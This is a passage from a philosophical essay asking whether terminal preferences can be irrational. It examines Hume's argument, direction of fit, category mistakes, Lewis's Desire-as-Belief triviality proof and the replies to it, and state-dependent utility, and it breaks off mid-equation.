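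Hume says that if a passion involves neither mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it." He gives three examples of preferences that are not contrary to reason: preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, and preferring what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater. So Hume's argument doesn't support the idea that self-interest is rational and all other motives need justification.

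Hume also explains why people think reason can oppose passion. When a woman turns down a drink for her health, it seems to her that reason has overcome her desire. In Hume's view, a calm passion has outweighed a violent one, and calm passions disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If Hume is right, the man with the scratched finger seems irrational to us because he lacks a calm passion that nearly everyone has.

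### What a desire represents

Taken literally, the third premise looks false. An angry person is usually angry with someone about something. The brother with the penicillin wants his sister to live, and "my sister will live" is either true or false. Philosophers call beliefs and desires of this kind propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude toward a proposition.

Hume may not have denied that a passion can have an object. *The Myth of Original Existence* disputes the common reading that he thought passions contain no ideas, and so nothing that could conflict with a belief. Hume wrote only that a passion has no "representative quality" that makes it a copy of something else, and a passion could have an object without being a copy of it.

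A Humean can accept that desires have propositional content. One person may believe that the sister will live, another may doubt it, and the brother may want it, all with the same proposition in mind. David Velleman holds in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that the content is neutral between such attitudes. If she dies, anyone who believed that she would live was mistaken, but the brother is only disappointed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person desires. A Humean can then weaken the third premise to the claim that a desire doesn't represent its object as being the case, which is enough for Hume's conclusion.

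Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit," and usually explain it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarizes. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine instead, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

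The "should" in this explanation also needs explaining. Michael Smith tried to replace it with facts about how beliefs and desires behave. Roughly, a belief that it is dry outside tends to disappear when the person sees rain, whereas a desire that it be dry tends to survive and to dispose the person to do something about it. But not every such disposition is a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player whose thought that she is about to double-fault may dispose her to do so, which hardly shows that she wants to. Some beliefs also survive any amount of contrary evidence. If we say that such a belief ought to have disappeared, we are applying a standard to it, and the question was whether any standard applies to desires.

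Even if direction of fit is a real difference between beliefs and desires, it shows only that a desire isn't at fault for failing to match the world. A desire might have other faults. A shopping list can't be false, but a list with nine bags of salt and no food is a bad list. The Humean will answer that the list is bad because the household wants to eat, whereas a terminal preference serves no further purpose by which anyone could judge it. That may be true, but it assumes that only a person's purposes can make a list or a preference bad. This assumption is instrumentalism, and direction of fit doesn't establish it.

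Some philosophers deny even the modest version of the third premise. Stampe, Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum have each argued that to desire something is, roughly, for it to seem good. If so, a desire does represent its object as good. The man who wants agony for its own sake would be under something like an illusion, because agony seems good to him but isn't.

Humeans have several replies. People sometimes appear to want things that don't seem good to them, as when someone in despair wants to smash his own work because it is worth keeping. Infants also want things, and it is doubtful that anything seems good to them in the required sense. A Humean could also accept the view and still deny that the desire is irrational. A straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know that it is straight. The appearance is false, but having it is not irrational, and a Humean can say the same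 about agony's seeming good. The man to whom agony seems good would be irrational only if he believed the appearance against the evidence. Some philosophers therefore make the stronger claim that a desire is itself a belief about what is good.

### Irrational without being false

According to the first premise, only what is false can be contrary to reason. Even beliefs are a problem for this premise. A man who concludes from tea leaves that the bridge will collapse this year holds an unreasonable belief, even if the bridge does collapse. Whether or not it rains, Ines's credence of 60 percent in rain isn't exactly false, but it would be irrational if she had just read a reliable forecast of a 5 percent chance.

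The Humean can repair the premise by tying irrationality to lack of evidence instead of falsity, since nothing could be evidence that a preference is true. But the repaired argument shows only that terminal preferences can't be irrational in the epistemic sense, which hardly anyone disputes. Hume's conclusion also requires that evidence is the only kind of rational support for an attitude.

Intentions cast doubt on the premise that only what can be false can be irrational. Suppose Clara intends to be in Paris this evening and knows that the noon train is the only way to get there in time, but also intends to stay at her desk until two. Her belief about the train is true, and her intentions are neither true nor false, yet she is irrational if anyone is. A plan can also be irrational without being false, if its steps can't all be carried out. So the fact that a terminal preference can't be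 false doesn't by itself show that it can't be irrational.

One could reply that Clara does have a false belief, because intending to do something perhaps involves believing that one will do it. She would then believe that she will be in Paris tonight and that she will be at her desk until two, and these beliefs conflict with what she knows about the train. This would bring her case back under the first premise. But people often seem to intend things without believing they will succeed. A smoker who has failed to quit six times may sincerely intend to quit and put his chances at one in five.

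Another reply is that Clara's intentions are at fault only in combination. Given what she knows, she can't carry out both, much as contradictory beliefs can't both be true. A single preference for something possible can always be satisfied, so it can't be at fault in this way. This position is reasonable, and it agrees with the treatment of cyclic preferences as irrational only in combination, but it is no longer Hume's argument. Like each intention alone, the pair can't be false, so if that protected an attitude from criticism, it would protect the pair too. The defense of the man who wants agony now rests on the claim that fitting together is the only rational standard for attitudes that aren't beliefs. That claim needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from anything about truth.

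The Humean might instead insist on the first premise as Hume wrote it and deny that Clara is, strictly speaking, unreasonable, because she has made no false judgment about trains. Scholars dispute whether Hume would have given this reply.

### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Philosophers commonly call the view that reason only finds means to ends "Humean," and parts of Hume's text support the label. He says that reason serves the passions by discovering causes, and that one of two ways a passion can be called unreasonable is when the person chooses means insufficient for the end. But he faults only the judgment about means. He never says that a person who wants the end, judges the means correctly and then does nothing has gone against reason.

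Elijah Millgram takes this second side of the text seriously and reads Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason. If reason deals only in truth and falsehood, it can establish that the noon train goes to Paris, but taking the train involves no further reasoning. Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the more familiar interpretation, in which Hume has an instrumentalist theory of practical reasoning. Christine Korsgaard uses the sceptical argument against instrumentalists.

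Piper examines a different attempt to soften Hume's claim. Some commentators have suggested that his remarks about the scratched finger are exaggerations, and that he sets rational limits on final ends elsewhere in the *Treatise*. They point to his discussion of the calm passions and to the "steady and general view" by which people correct the biases of their own position. Piper reconstructs the relevant passages and concludes that Hume means what he says. In her terms, he accepts both a positive thesis, that rationality consists in finding the most efficient means to our ends, and a negative one, that reason provides no criteria for calling those ends rational.

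Piper thinks this counts against Hume. One of her examples is Howard Hughes, the billionaire who in his last years kept himself in a drugged haze, watched old films over and over in a dark and dirty room, avoided all human contact and went on accumulating money and land. Another is a person whose aim is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. She finds such ends "patently irrational" and objects that the negative thesis can't explain why. A defender of Hume could reply that the first example is persuasive largely because of facts about Hughes that the negative thesis doesn't address. We suspect that he was ill, that the drugs had affected his judgment, and that he wanted other things which this life made impossible. The howler is a better test because we can more easily imagine him healthy, well informed and content, but it is then less obvious that he is irrational and not merely strange.

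Whatever Hume himself thought, anyone who uses his argument has to choose how strictly to read its first premise. If the premise is strict enough to protect every terminal preference from rational criticism, it also protects Clara. Loosening it enough to let us criticize Clara means it no longer shows that the man who wants agony is safe from such criticism.

### The charge of a category mistake

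People who accept Hume's conclusion often add that calling a terminal preference irrational is a category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it against the idea of the mind as a ghostly thing inside the body. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university to be another item of the same kind, when it is the way everything he has seen is organized.

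Ryle was more interested in mistakes by people who can use the concepts in familiar situations and go wrong only in abstract thought. A student of politics knows how the Church of England is related to the Home Office, but gets stuck when he asks how either of them is related to the British Constitution. The constitution is not another institution, so the relations between institutions can't be "asserted or denied" between it and the Church or the Home Office. As long as the student thinks of it as an institution, it will seem to him a mysteriously hidden one.

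Category mistakes are hard to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* offers no definition and explains why the usual ones fail. If a category mistake meant giving a thing a property that only things of another category have, then "two is odd" would be one, since only odd numbers are odd. The entry relies instead on a distinctive kind of strangeness that we can recognize in examples such as "the number two is blue." The negation, "the number two isn't blue," sounds just as strange.

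By this test, "Tom's wish to stay dry is false" does seem to be a category mistake, and "Tom's wish to stay dry isn't false" sounds about as odd. But "his wish to be in agony is irrational" doesn't strike most people as odd in the way a blue number would, even if they disagree with it. When it does sound odd, that may be because of what the listener already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that "the priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who don't. Similarly, "irrational wish" may sound like a category mistake to a convinced instrumentalist.

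A Humean can point out that generations of competent speakers talked about minds as if they were a special kind of thing, and Ryle's opponents didn't hear anything odd in that either. Perhaps those who call terminal preferences irrational are like the student of politics. They know how a belief can be at fault, assume that a preference can be at fault in the same way, and end up looking for a mysterious value in the world that the preference has failed to match. This may be true of some realists. But Ryle could explain to the student what a constitution is and why it isn't an institution. The corresponding explanation for preferences would have to be that only things that can be false can be irrational, which is Hume's first premise again. So the charge of a category mistake vividly restates his conclusion without adding support for it.

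If calling a terminal preference irrational is a category mistake, the Humean may not be entitled to say that no terminal preference is irrational. Ryle thought that category mistakes are meaningless, and most linguists still seem to agree. If "his wish is irrational" is meaningless, "his wish isn't irrational" is presumably meaningless too, and so is the Humean's claim. Quine disagreed with Ryle and attributed the view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences." If category mistakes are simply false, as Quine and Arthur Prior thought, then the Humean's claim can be trivially true, like "the number two isn't blue." The Humean can avoid the problem by saying instead that the word "irrational" doesn't apply to terminal preferences.

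If calling a terminal preference irrational is a category mistake, so is calling it rational, because terminal preferences are then arational rather than rationally permitted. Hume says that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion. His followers are sometimes less careful and slip from "wanting to howl at the moon isn't irrational" to "wanting to howl at the moon is perfectly rational." If Hume is right, someone who defends his hobby by saying that there is nothing irrational about it is correct, but there is also nothing irrational about wanting the world destroyed.

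A Humean can still criticize a mother who wants her children to suffer. In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume says that actions can be laudable or blameable but not reasonable or unreasonable, and he traces this praise and blame to feeling. So the Humean can call her wish cruel and try to stop her from acting on it, but can't accuse her of a mistake in reasoning. Some people find this intolerable, perhaps because they want "irrational" to express a criticism that she would have to accept whatever she cares about. Others find it harmless and tend to think that "cruel" is the more serious charge.

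### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Hume's conclusion has a modern version on LessWrong, the rationality community website that Yudkowsky founded. *The utility function is not up for grabs* explains that the constraints of decision theory exist to help people win and do not specify what counts as winning. Rationality therefore can't constrain what a person wants, with some exceptions.

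The contributors changed their minds about the exceptions. According to the edit history on LessWrong, the first version, from 2009, made an exception only for supposed wants that are logically contradictory and so couldn't exist. Vladimir Nesov then rewrote the exception to cover cases where what people thought they wanted isn't what they actually wanted, or is "just plain inconsistent." He explained that beliefs about goals can be wrong because they don't accurately reflect the goals. This is close to Hume, since the fault is in a belief and not in the want. But the exception for inconsistency has no counterpart in Hume's argument about truth, because inconsistent preferences, like Clara's intentions, are not false.

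In January 2012 two users argued about the saying on its discussion page. The argument was about whether a utility function is like a prior, which is a credence that someone holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Bayes' theorem shows how to get from a prior to a posterior, the credence that one should have afterwards. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

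Suppose two engineers wonder whether the town's bridge has a hidden crack. One starts with a credence of 1/2 and the other with 1/10, so their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. A test is three times as likely to come out positive if there is a crack as if there isn't, and it comes out positive. Their odds become 3 to 1 and 3 to 9, so their credences are now 3/4 and 1/4. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

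The user DanielLC thought the saying had things backwards, and that the utility function *is* up for grabs. He wrote that posteriors follow from priors and leave people no choice, but that people can have their own utility functions. Nesov replied that a utility function is like a prior, and that a person cannot change it because it is "part of the problem statement."

DanielLC and Nesov seem to have meant different things by "up for grabs." DanielLC meant that different people may have different utility functions, as Ana and Ben do. Nesov meant that someone who is working out what to do can't alter the utility function to make the problem easier. If Ana finds that the new bridge is too expensive, she can't solve her problem by deciding to care less about a collapse. Both points are correct and compatible, and neither rules out an unreasonable utility function. Similarly, a pupil working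 out the shortest route from Leeds to York for a school exercise shouldn't change the destination, even if York is a foolish place to go.

The comparison with priors may even count against the saying. Someone whose prior favors "all emeralds are grue" over "all emeralds are green" can apply Bayes' theorem correctly, and most people would still call that prior unreasonable. If they are right, a prior can be criticized even though it is an input to the calculation, and it is unclear why a utility function can't be. A subjective Bayesian, who thinks any coherent prior is permissible, can consistently exempt both from criticism.

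Evidence can bring people with different priors close to agreement, but it can't do the same for people with different utility functions. If the test on the bridge comes out positive five times in independent trials, the engineers' odds rise to 243 to 1 and 27 to 1. Both are then more than 96 percent sure that there is a crack, and their different starting points almost cease to matter. No series of tests on the bridge will bring Ana's 500 and Ben's 100 together. This supports Hume's claim that preferences can't be checked against the facts as beliefs can. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with favoring "grue" before any evidence comes in, so it can't show that we can criticize inputs only when evidence would correct them.

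### How philosophers divide

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers around the world for their opinions on 100 questions. One of these asked whether they accepted or leaned toward an Aristotelian, a Humean or a Kantian view of practical reason. Roughly, Humeans make a person's reasons depend on her desires, Kantians think that reason itself makes demands on the will, and Aristotelians connect practical reason with what it is for a human being to live well. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 888 who answered:

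| View of practical reason | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| Humean | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| Kantian | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| Other | 21.5% | |

The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100 because respondents could choose several answers. Another 249 people skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. The sample is not ideal. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. This was also one of 60 additional questions, each assigned to a random sixth of the respondents. Respondents could choose to answer more questions than they were assigned, and most of those who saw this one had done so.

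So the Humean view had substantial support but fell well short of a majority. We can't infer from this how many philosophers think a terminal preference can be irrational. Someone could tie all reasons to desires and still reject Hume's argument about truth, and a Kantian might find irrationality in the principles people act on rather than in what they want. On a related question about belief, 70 percent of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 percent thought they can't. Most respondents therefore accept that reason can permit more than one answer even when the answers can be true or false, but this doesn't commit them to thinking that every answer is rational.

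## Whether preferring something is believing it good

If wanting agony for its own sake is the same as believing that agony is good, someone who wants it may have a false preference. Hume would then be wrong that passions don't represent anything, and evidence could count against a terminal preference as it does against any other belief.

The philosopher David Lewis tested this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999). He begins with a case his opponents like, in which a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. The opponents say a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that you had two desires, a warm one for Neiss's company and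 a cold one to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people too.

Lewis's opponents could reply that the cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Introspection is unlikely to settle this. But beliefs and desires both come in degrees, and if they are the same thing, their degrees must match. In his 1996 sequel, *Desire as belief II*, Lewis takes Hume's remark about reason and the passions to mean that our actions serve our values according to our credences.

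### The thesis in numbers

Let $C(A)$ be a person's credence that $A$ is true, and let $V(A)$ be how much she values its being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis takes $V$ from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which any proposition can have a value, not only a complete outcome. The value of $A$ is the average value of the fully specific ways $w$ in which $A$ could come true, weighted by her credence in each of them given $A$:

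$$V(A) = \sum_{w} C(w \mid A)\,V(w)$$

Lewis writes $\mathring{A}$, pronounced "A-halo", for the proposition that $A$ is good. His Desire-as-Belief thesis is that for every $A$, and in every rational state of mind,

$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A})$$

So someone who is 70 percent sure that a new bridge would be good values it at 0.7. This requires only that the two numbers match. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that philosophers who think beliefs and desires are distinct might also want the numbers to match in a rational person. But if preferring something were the same as believing it good, the numbers would have to match in every case, so a proof that they can't always match would refute that claim too.

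### Four cases and one piece of news

Lewis's simplest proof, from 1996, needs one further assumption, which later writers call Invariance: learning that $A$ is true doesn't change the value of $A$. The formula for $V(A)$ suggests why. Its weights are already credences given $A$, so learning $A$ doesn't change them. The values of the fully specific cases shouldn't change either, because each case specifies everything relevant, including what is good. Lewis considers a case in which pain is the sole good and we are all about to suffer excruciating pain forever, and says that this would be good. He gives the case almost no credence because he thinks pain is no good, but this doesn't lower the value he assigns to it.

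Write $V_A$ and $C_A$ for the person's values and credences after she learns $A$. Then:

- $C(\mathring{A}) = V(A)$, by the thesis;
- $V(A) = V_A(A)$, by Invariance;
- $V_A(A) = C_A(\mathring{A})$, because the thesis must still hold after she learns $A$;
- $C_A(\mathring{A}) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$, by the usual rule for updating credences.

So $C(\mathring{A}) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$. Her credence that $A$ is good has to be independent of whether $A$ is true, and has to stay independent whatever else she learns. Ordinary evidence can easily end this independence.

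Suppose the council has voted on the bridge and Ana hasn't heard the result. Let $A$ be "the council replaces the bridge" and $\mathring{A}$ be "it would be good to replace it". She finds the four combinations equally likely:

| | Replacing it would be good | Replacing it wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council replaces the bridge | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council keeps the bridge | 1/4 | 1/4 |

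Her credence that replacing the bridge would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given that the council replaces it. Then she learns, from a source she trusts completely, that the council replaces the bridge or replacing it would be good, or both. This rules out the case where neither is true, at the bottom right, and leaves three cases with a credence of 1/3 each. Replacing the bridge would be good in two of the three, so her credence in $\mathring{A}$ is now 2/3. The council also replaces the bridge in two of the three, but replacing it would be good in just one of those two, so her credence in $\mathring{A}$ given $A$ is still 1/2.

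The news therefore changed Ana's belief but not her preference. Her credence that replacing the bridge would be good rose to 2/3, while the value of replacing it stayed at 1/2. That value is an average over the cases in which the council replaces the bridge. The news ruled out only a case in which the council keeps it, so the cases in the average are still equally likely relative to each other.

The credences behave normally. If a detective learns that at least one of two suspects was at the scene, she suspects each of them more. If she then learns that the first was there, she loses the added reason to suspect the second.

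Weakening the thesis so that value and credence need only be close, or proportional, doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap between the two can be large, in either direction. If Ana had thought it only 2 percent likely that the council would replace the bridge, the same news would have raised her credence in $\mathring{A}$ from 50 to 98 percent without changing her credence in $\mathring{A}$ given $A$. The thesis avoids this problem only in special cases, such as when she has already ruled out one of the four combinations. Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi state a related result in the title of their paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995).

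The proof does allow value and credence to match at a single moment, as Ana's do for this $A$ before the news. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz asks what someone would have to believe for value and credence to match for every proposition. His example is Frederic, who wants nothing for its own sake except that the world be as it ought to be. Suppose that half of Frederic's credence is in outcomes that are as they ought to be, and that $A$ is true in half of these and nowhere else. Then $A$ guarantees such an outcome, so if his values and credences match, he must be certain that $A$ ought to be the case. But the chance of such an outcome given that $A$ is false is still 1/3, so he must also have a credence of 1/3 that $A$ ought *not* to be the case. He therefore has to take seriously the possibility that both $A$ and its negation ought to be the case. This is strange for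 "ought", but less so for "good", since it can be good to go and also good to stay.

### Good if it happens

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied to Lewis by making the belief conditional. What matters to how much Ana values a new bridge is how likely it is to be good *given* that the council builds it:

$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A} \mid A)$$

In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the news, so the contradiction disappears. Price keeps Invariance and ordinary updating but rejects the assumption that the relevant belief is unconditional.

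Lewis replied that this version turns into a different doctrine, which he called Desire by Necessity. A fully specific case settles whether it is good, so anyone's credence that it is good, given that case, must be 1 or 0. If $G$ is the proposition that one of the good cases is actual, averaging over the cases gives $V(A) = C(G \mid A)$. On this view, all rational people agree on the value of each fully specific case and differ only about which one is likely to be actual.

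Lewis didn't try to refute Desire by Necessity. As Campbell (2017) reconstructs the exchange in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis was arguing against people who tie a person's desires to her beliefs but allow that equally rational and well-informed people may want different things. Price's formula rules out such differences. A realist about reasons might accept that, because if $G$ is the same for everyone, the man who wants agony has misjudged how likely agony is to be good. But the formula then can't support realism, because using it this way already assumes a single correct standard.

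Campbell thinks Price can avoid this result by letting each person have her own $G$. Ana's and Ben's preferences would then both match their beliefs, but the beliefs would be about different things, and neither preference would be false by a standard that applies to both.

### How sure and how good

Lewis's thesis has another problem that doesn't depend on new evidence. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two equally dear friends fall overboard. You are almost certain, and equally certain, that it would be good to save each one. You also think saving both is about twice as desirable as saving only one, meaning that you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither, where saving neither counts as zero. If value is a credence, saving both can't be worth more than 1, so saving one can't be worth much more than 1/2. The thesis therefore implies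 that you can't be much more confident that it would be good to save your friend than that a coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, you could be no more confident that it would be good to save any particular one than that a die will land on six.

The thesis uses one number both for how sure a person is that something is good and for how good she thinks it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, separates the two. Let $G_g$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree $g$. A rational person then values $A$ at its expected goodness:

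$$V(A) = \sum_{g} g \cdot C(G_g \mid A)$$

If saving one friend is good to degree 1/2 and saving both is good to degree 1, you can be certain of both judgments and still value saving both twice as much as saving one. Broome therefore rejects the claim that value equals any credence.

This is the formula for expected utility with degrees of goodness in place of utilities, and Broome says that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny this. So Broome's thesis is easier to defend than Lewis's, but it no longer helps to decide whether a terminal preference can be false. It also applies primarily to beliefs about complete outcomes. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, observes that we naturally want more, such as an account of how believing it good to give this money to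 charity can motivate someone to give it.

Even Broome's thesis may be open to doubt. Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. But anyone who accepts the proof can still keep the thesis by giving up one of the other conditions.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

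Lewis's proof treats "replacing the bridge would be good" as the same proposition before and after the news. Hájek and Pettit reject this. On the simplest contextualist accounts, when Ana calls something good, she means that she approves of it. When her state of mind changes, the sentence may express a different proposition. Her credence in the old proposition rises to 2/3, but that credence no longer has to match her preference. Lewis required a single halo proposition for each $A$, one whose credence matches the preference in every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit allow the proposition to vary with the state of mind.

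Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy. After the news, Ana values replacing the bridge at 1/2. If she also has a credence of 1/2 that a coin landed heads, her credence in that proposition matches her preference, but this doesn't make her preference a belief about the coin. We need some reason to think that the matching proposition is about what is good. Hájek and Pettit agree that such a reason is needed, and add that a matching proposition may not always exist. If we consider only the three remaining cases of the example, Ana's possible credences are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, none of which equals 1/2.

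Hájek and Pettit offer theories of value that could pick out the right proposition, but the simplest of these has the same problem as contextualism, that Ana and Ben no longer contradict each other. They answer that people may assume that their minds work alike. A difference in approval would then be a sign that one person has formed an attitude badly, and the two would have something to discuss. This is plausible for two engineers with similar aims. Applied to the man who wants agony, it assumes that his mind would work like ours if nothing had gone wrong, which his defenders deny.

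"Right" may be a better candidate than "good". Many consequentialists call an act right if it maximizes expected goodness by the agent's own credences. What is right then varies with her information, even if what is good is the same for everyone. A realist could accept this, since it makes rightness relative to a probability function without making goodness relative to a utility function. But the link this restores is between a preference and a belief that is partly about the agent's own state of mind. Hájek and Pettit concede that such a link may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he was surely more concerned to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on them.

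Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar position by rejecting Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news that it is true would be. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" always has the same value, usually zero, because it tells you nothing new. As you become certain of $A$, the value of $A$ approaches the same number. If you are nearly sure that you will live through the day, hearing that you will doesn't excite you much, just as you wouldn't pay for something you already have.

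Value as news is a reasonable thing to measure, but it fits badly with the idea that preferring is believing. A mother who learns that her son has survived an operation would have to lose her confidence that his survival is good, because its value to her as news has dropped to zero. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of claims about goodness change as she learns. They stress that her ranking of complete outcomes can stay the same while the numbers assigned to them change, as temperatures do when someone moves the zero on the scale. An objectivist can therefore accept their account, but "good to degree 0.7" no longer names a fixed fact that the mother could believe in both before and after the operation.

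### Keeping facts and values apart

It is hard to imagine Ana learning "the council replaces the bridge or replacing it would be good" without learning anything more specific. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) avoid the contradiction by excluding evidence that mixes facts and values like this. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and consider people whose credences about one are independent of their credences about the other. The credence in any combination of a factual and an evaluative proposition is then the product of the credences in each. If $A$ is purely factual and $\mathring{A}$ is purely evaluative, value and belief still match after someone learns new facts. Bradley and List keep both the thesis and Invariance, but reject the assumption that the match has to hold after every kind of evidence.

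If facts and values are independent, no fact can be evidence about what is good. Suppose Ana learns that a councillor whose judgment she respects voted to replace the bridge. She should probably become more confident that replacing it would be good, but independence rules this out. It also means that a survey of the bridge couldn't change her mind about replacing it. Partly for such reasons, Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the independence thesis applies only to complete factual descriptions of a world, which already include the state of the bridge. That version is about something close to terminal preferences, but it still doesn't allow the councillor's vote to be evidence about what is good.

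Bradley and List would rather give up Invariance where facts and values are correlated. They describe a decathlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, and who therefore hopes that athletic excellence depends more on jumping. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might hope that it depends more on running. Lewis could answer that a fully specific case settles both how she performs and what counts as excellence. He could add that she has wanted to excel all along, and that the news changes only how likely she thinks she is to excel by each standard.

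Williams questions the same step in Lewis's proof without dividing the world in two. Someone can accept the usual rule for updating and still hold that there are some propositions a person could not learn while remaining rational. Perhaps nobody can receive information about $A$ without changing some of her views about what is good. This is plausible, but the reply is incomplete until someone explains which kinds of learning are possible.

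Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that the thesis might survive in causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. We then can't infer that learning $A$ leaves its value unchanged. Williams shows that the contradiction returns in some standard versions of causal decision theory if we also assume that people match their credences to known objective chances.

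### The theorem and facts about value

Some philosophers have drawn large conclusions from Lewis's theorem. Campbell quotes Graham Oddie, who called it "a massive problem for realism about value", and Ruth Weintraub, who wrote that it "entails subjectivism about ethics". Oddie thinks the argument is unsound. He worried because an ideal person would have true beliefs about what is good and desires that match them, and the theorem seems to prevent her from keeping them matched as she learns.

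But the proof doesn't depend on what $\mathring{A}$ is about. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it could also be the proposition that $A$ would satisfy the person's own desires. Suppose Ana isn't sure whether a new bridge would satisfy her. If we replace "it would be good" with "I would be satisfied" throughout the example, her credence still rises to 2/3 on the same kind of news, and it is still 1/2 given that the council replaces the bridge. That doesn't mean there are no facts about what satisfies Ana. So the theorem can't show that there are no facts about what is good, and it is as much a problem for a subjectivist who wants desire and belief to match as it is for a realist.

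Given Invariance and unrestricted updating, the theorem rules out a particular equation between the value of $A$ and the credence in one fixed proposition. This removes the simplest way of making preferences true or false, but it does not rule out Desire by Necessity. On that view, a person who ranks agony above comfort may be acting on a false belief about which is good. A realist can also give up the equation altogether, agree with Hume that preferences are neither true nor false, and still hold that preferences can be at fault in some other way.

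## Whether beliefs and preferences can be told apart

Ana votes to replace the bridge because she gives a collapse a weight of 500 and a probability of 10 percent. She would vote the same way if she gave it a weight of 100 and a probability of 50 percent, since the expected loss is 50 either way. Someone who knows only how she votes can't tell which description is right. The defense of terminal preferences depends on the difference, because a probability of 50 percent is unreasonable if all the evidence points to 10, whereas a weight of 500 is supposed to be safe from that criticism. If there is no fact about which description fits Ana, the question of whether she has made a mistake has no answer.

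### What bets reveal

Economists usually infer beliefs from bets. If a woman would rather bet on rain than on sunshine, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives an example of how this inference can fail. You ask a local expert who will win an election in a distant country. She is confident that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks this would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore sees no point in betting on him, and you would infer the wrong beliefs from her bets.

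Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the utility of the money depends on which state of the world is actual. In his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), Aumann put the best-known case to Savage, the statistician who had shown how to derive both credences and utilities from choices. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli makes Mr. Smith a surgeon, so that his opinion of her chances is worth having, and works out which bets he would make under different assumptions about how he would react to her death.

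Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but would become more cautious as a widower, so that a sum $x$ would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. He can bet on failure, or on the operation succeeding and a one-in-five lottery ticket winning, a combination he gives a 10 percent chance. With a prize of 100, the bet on the combination is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on failure only 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of 9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. So he seems to think failure is less likely than the combination when the prize is large, and more likely when it is small. If as a widower he would instead renounce worldly goods and regard money as a burden, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

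In these cases his choices break Savage's axioms, so an observer can see that something is wrong with the method. Baccelli stresses that Mr. Smith need not be irrational. The axiom that the cautious husband breaks requires people to bet on the same event whatever the prize, and it isn't irrational for grief to change a man's attitude to risk.

It is harder to notice the problem when the choices break no axiom. Suppose that all of Mr. Smith's bets fit a credence of 0.5 in each result and a single utility function $u$. They then also fit credences of 0.8 in success and 0.2 in failure, if we multiply $u$ by 0.625 for the case where his wife lives and by 2.5 for the case where she dies. For a bet that pays $x$ if she lives and $y$ if she dies,

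$$0.5\,u(x) + 0.5\,u(y) = 0.8 \times 0.625\,u(x) + 0.2 \times 2.5\,u(y)$$

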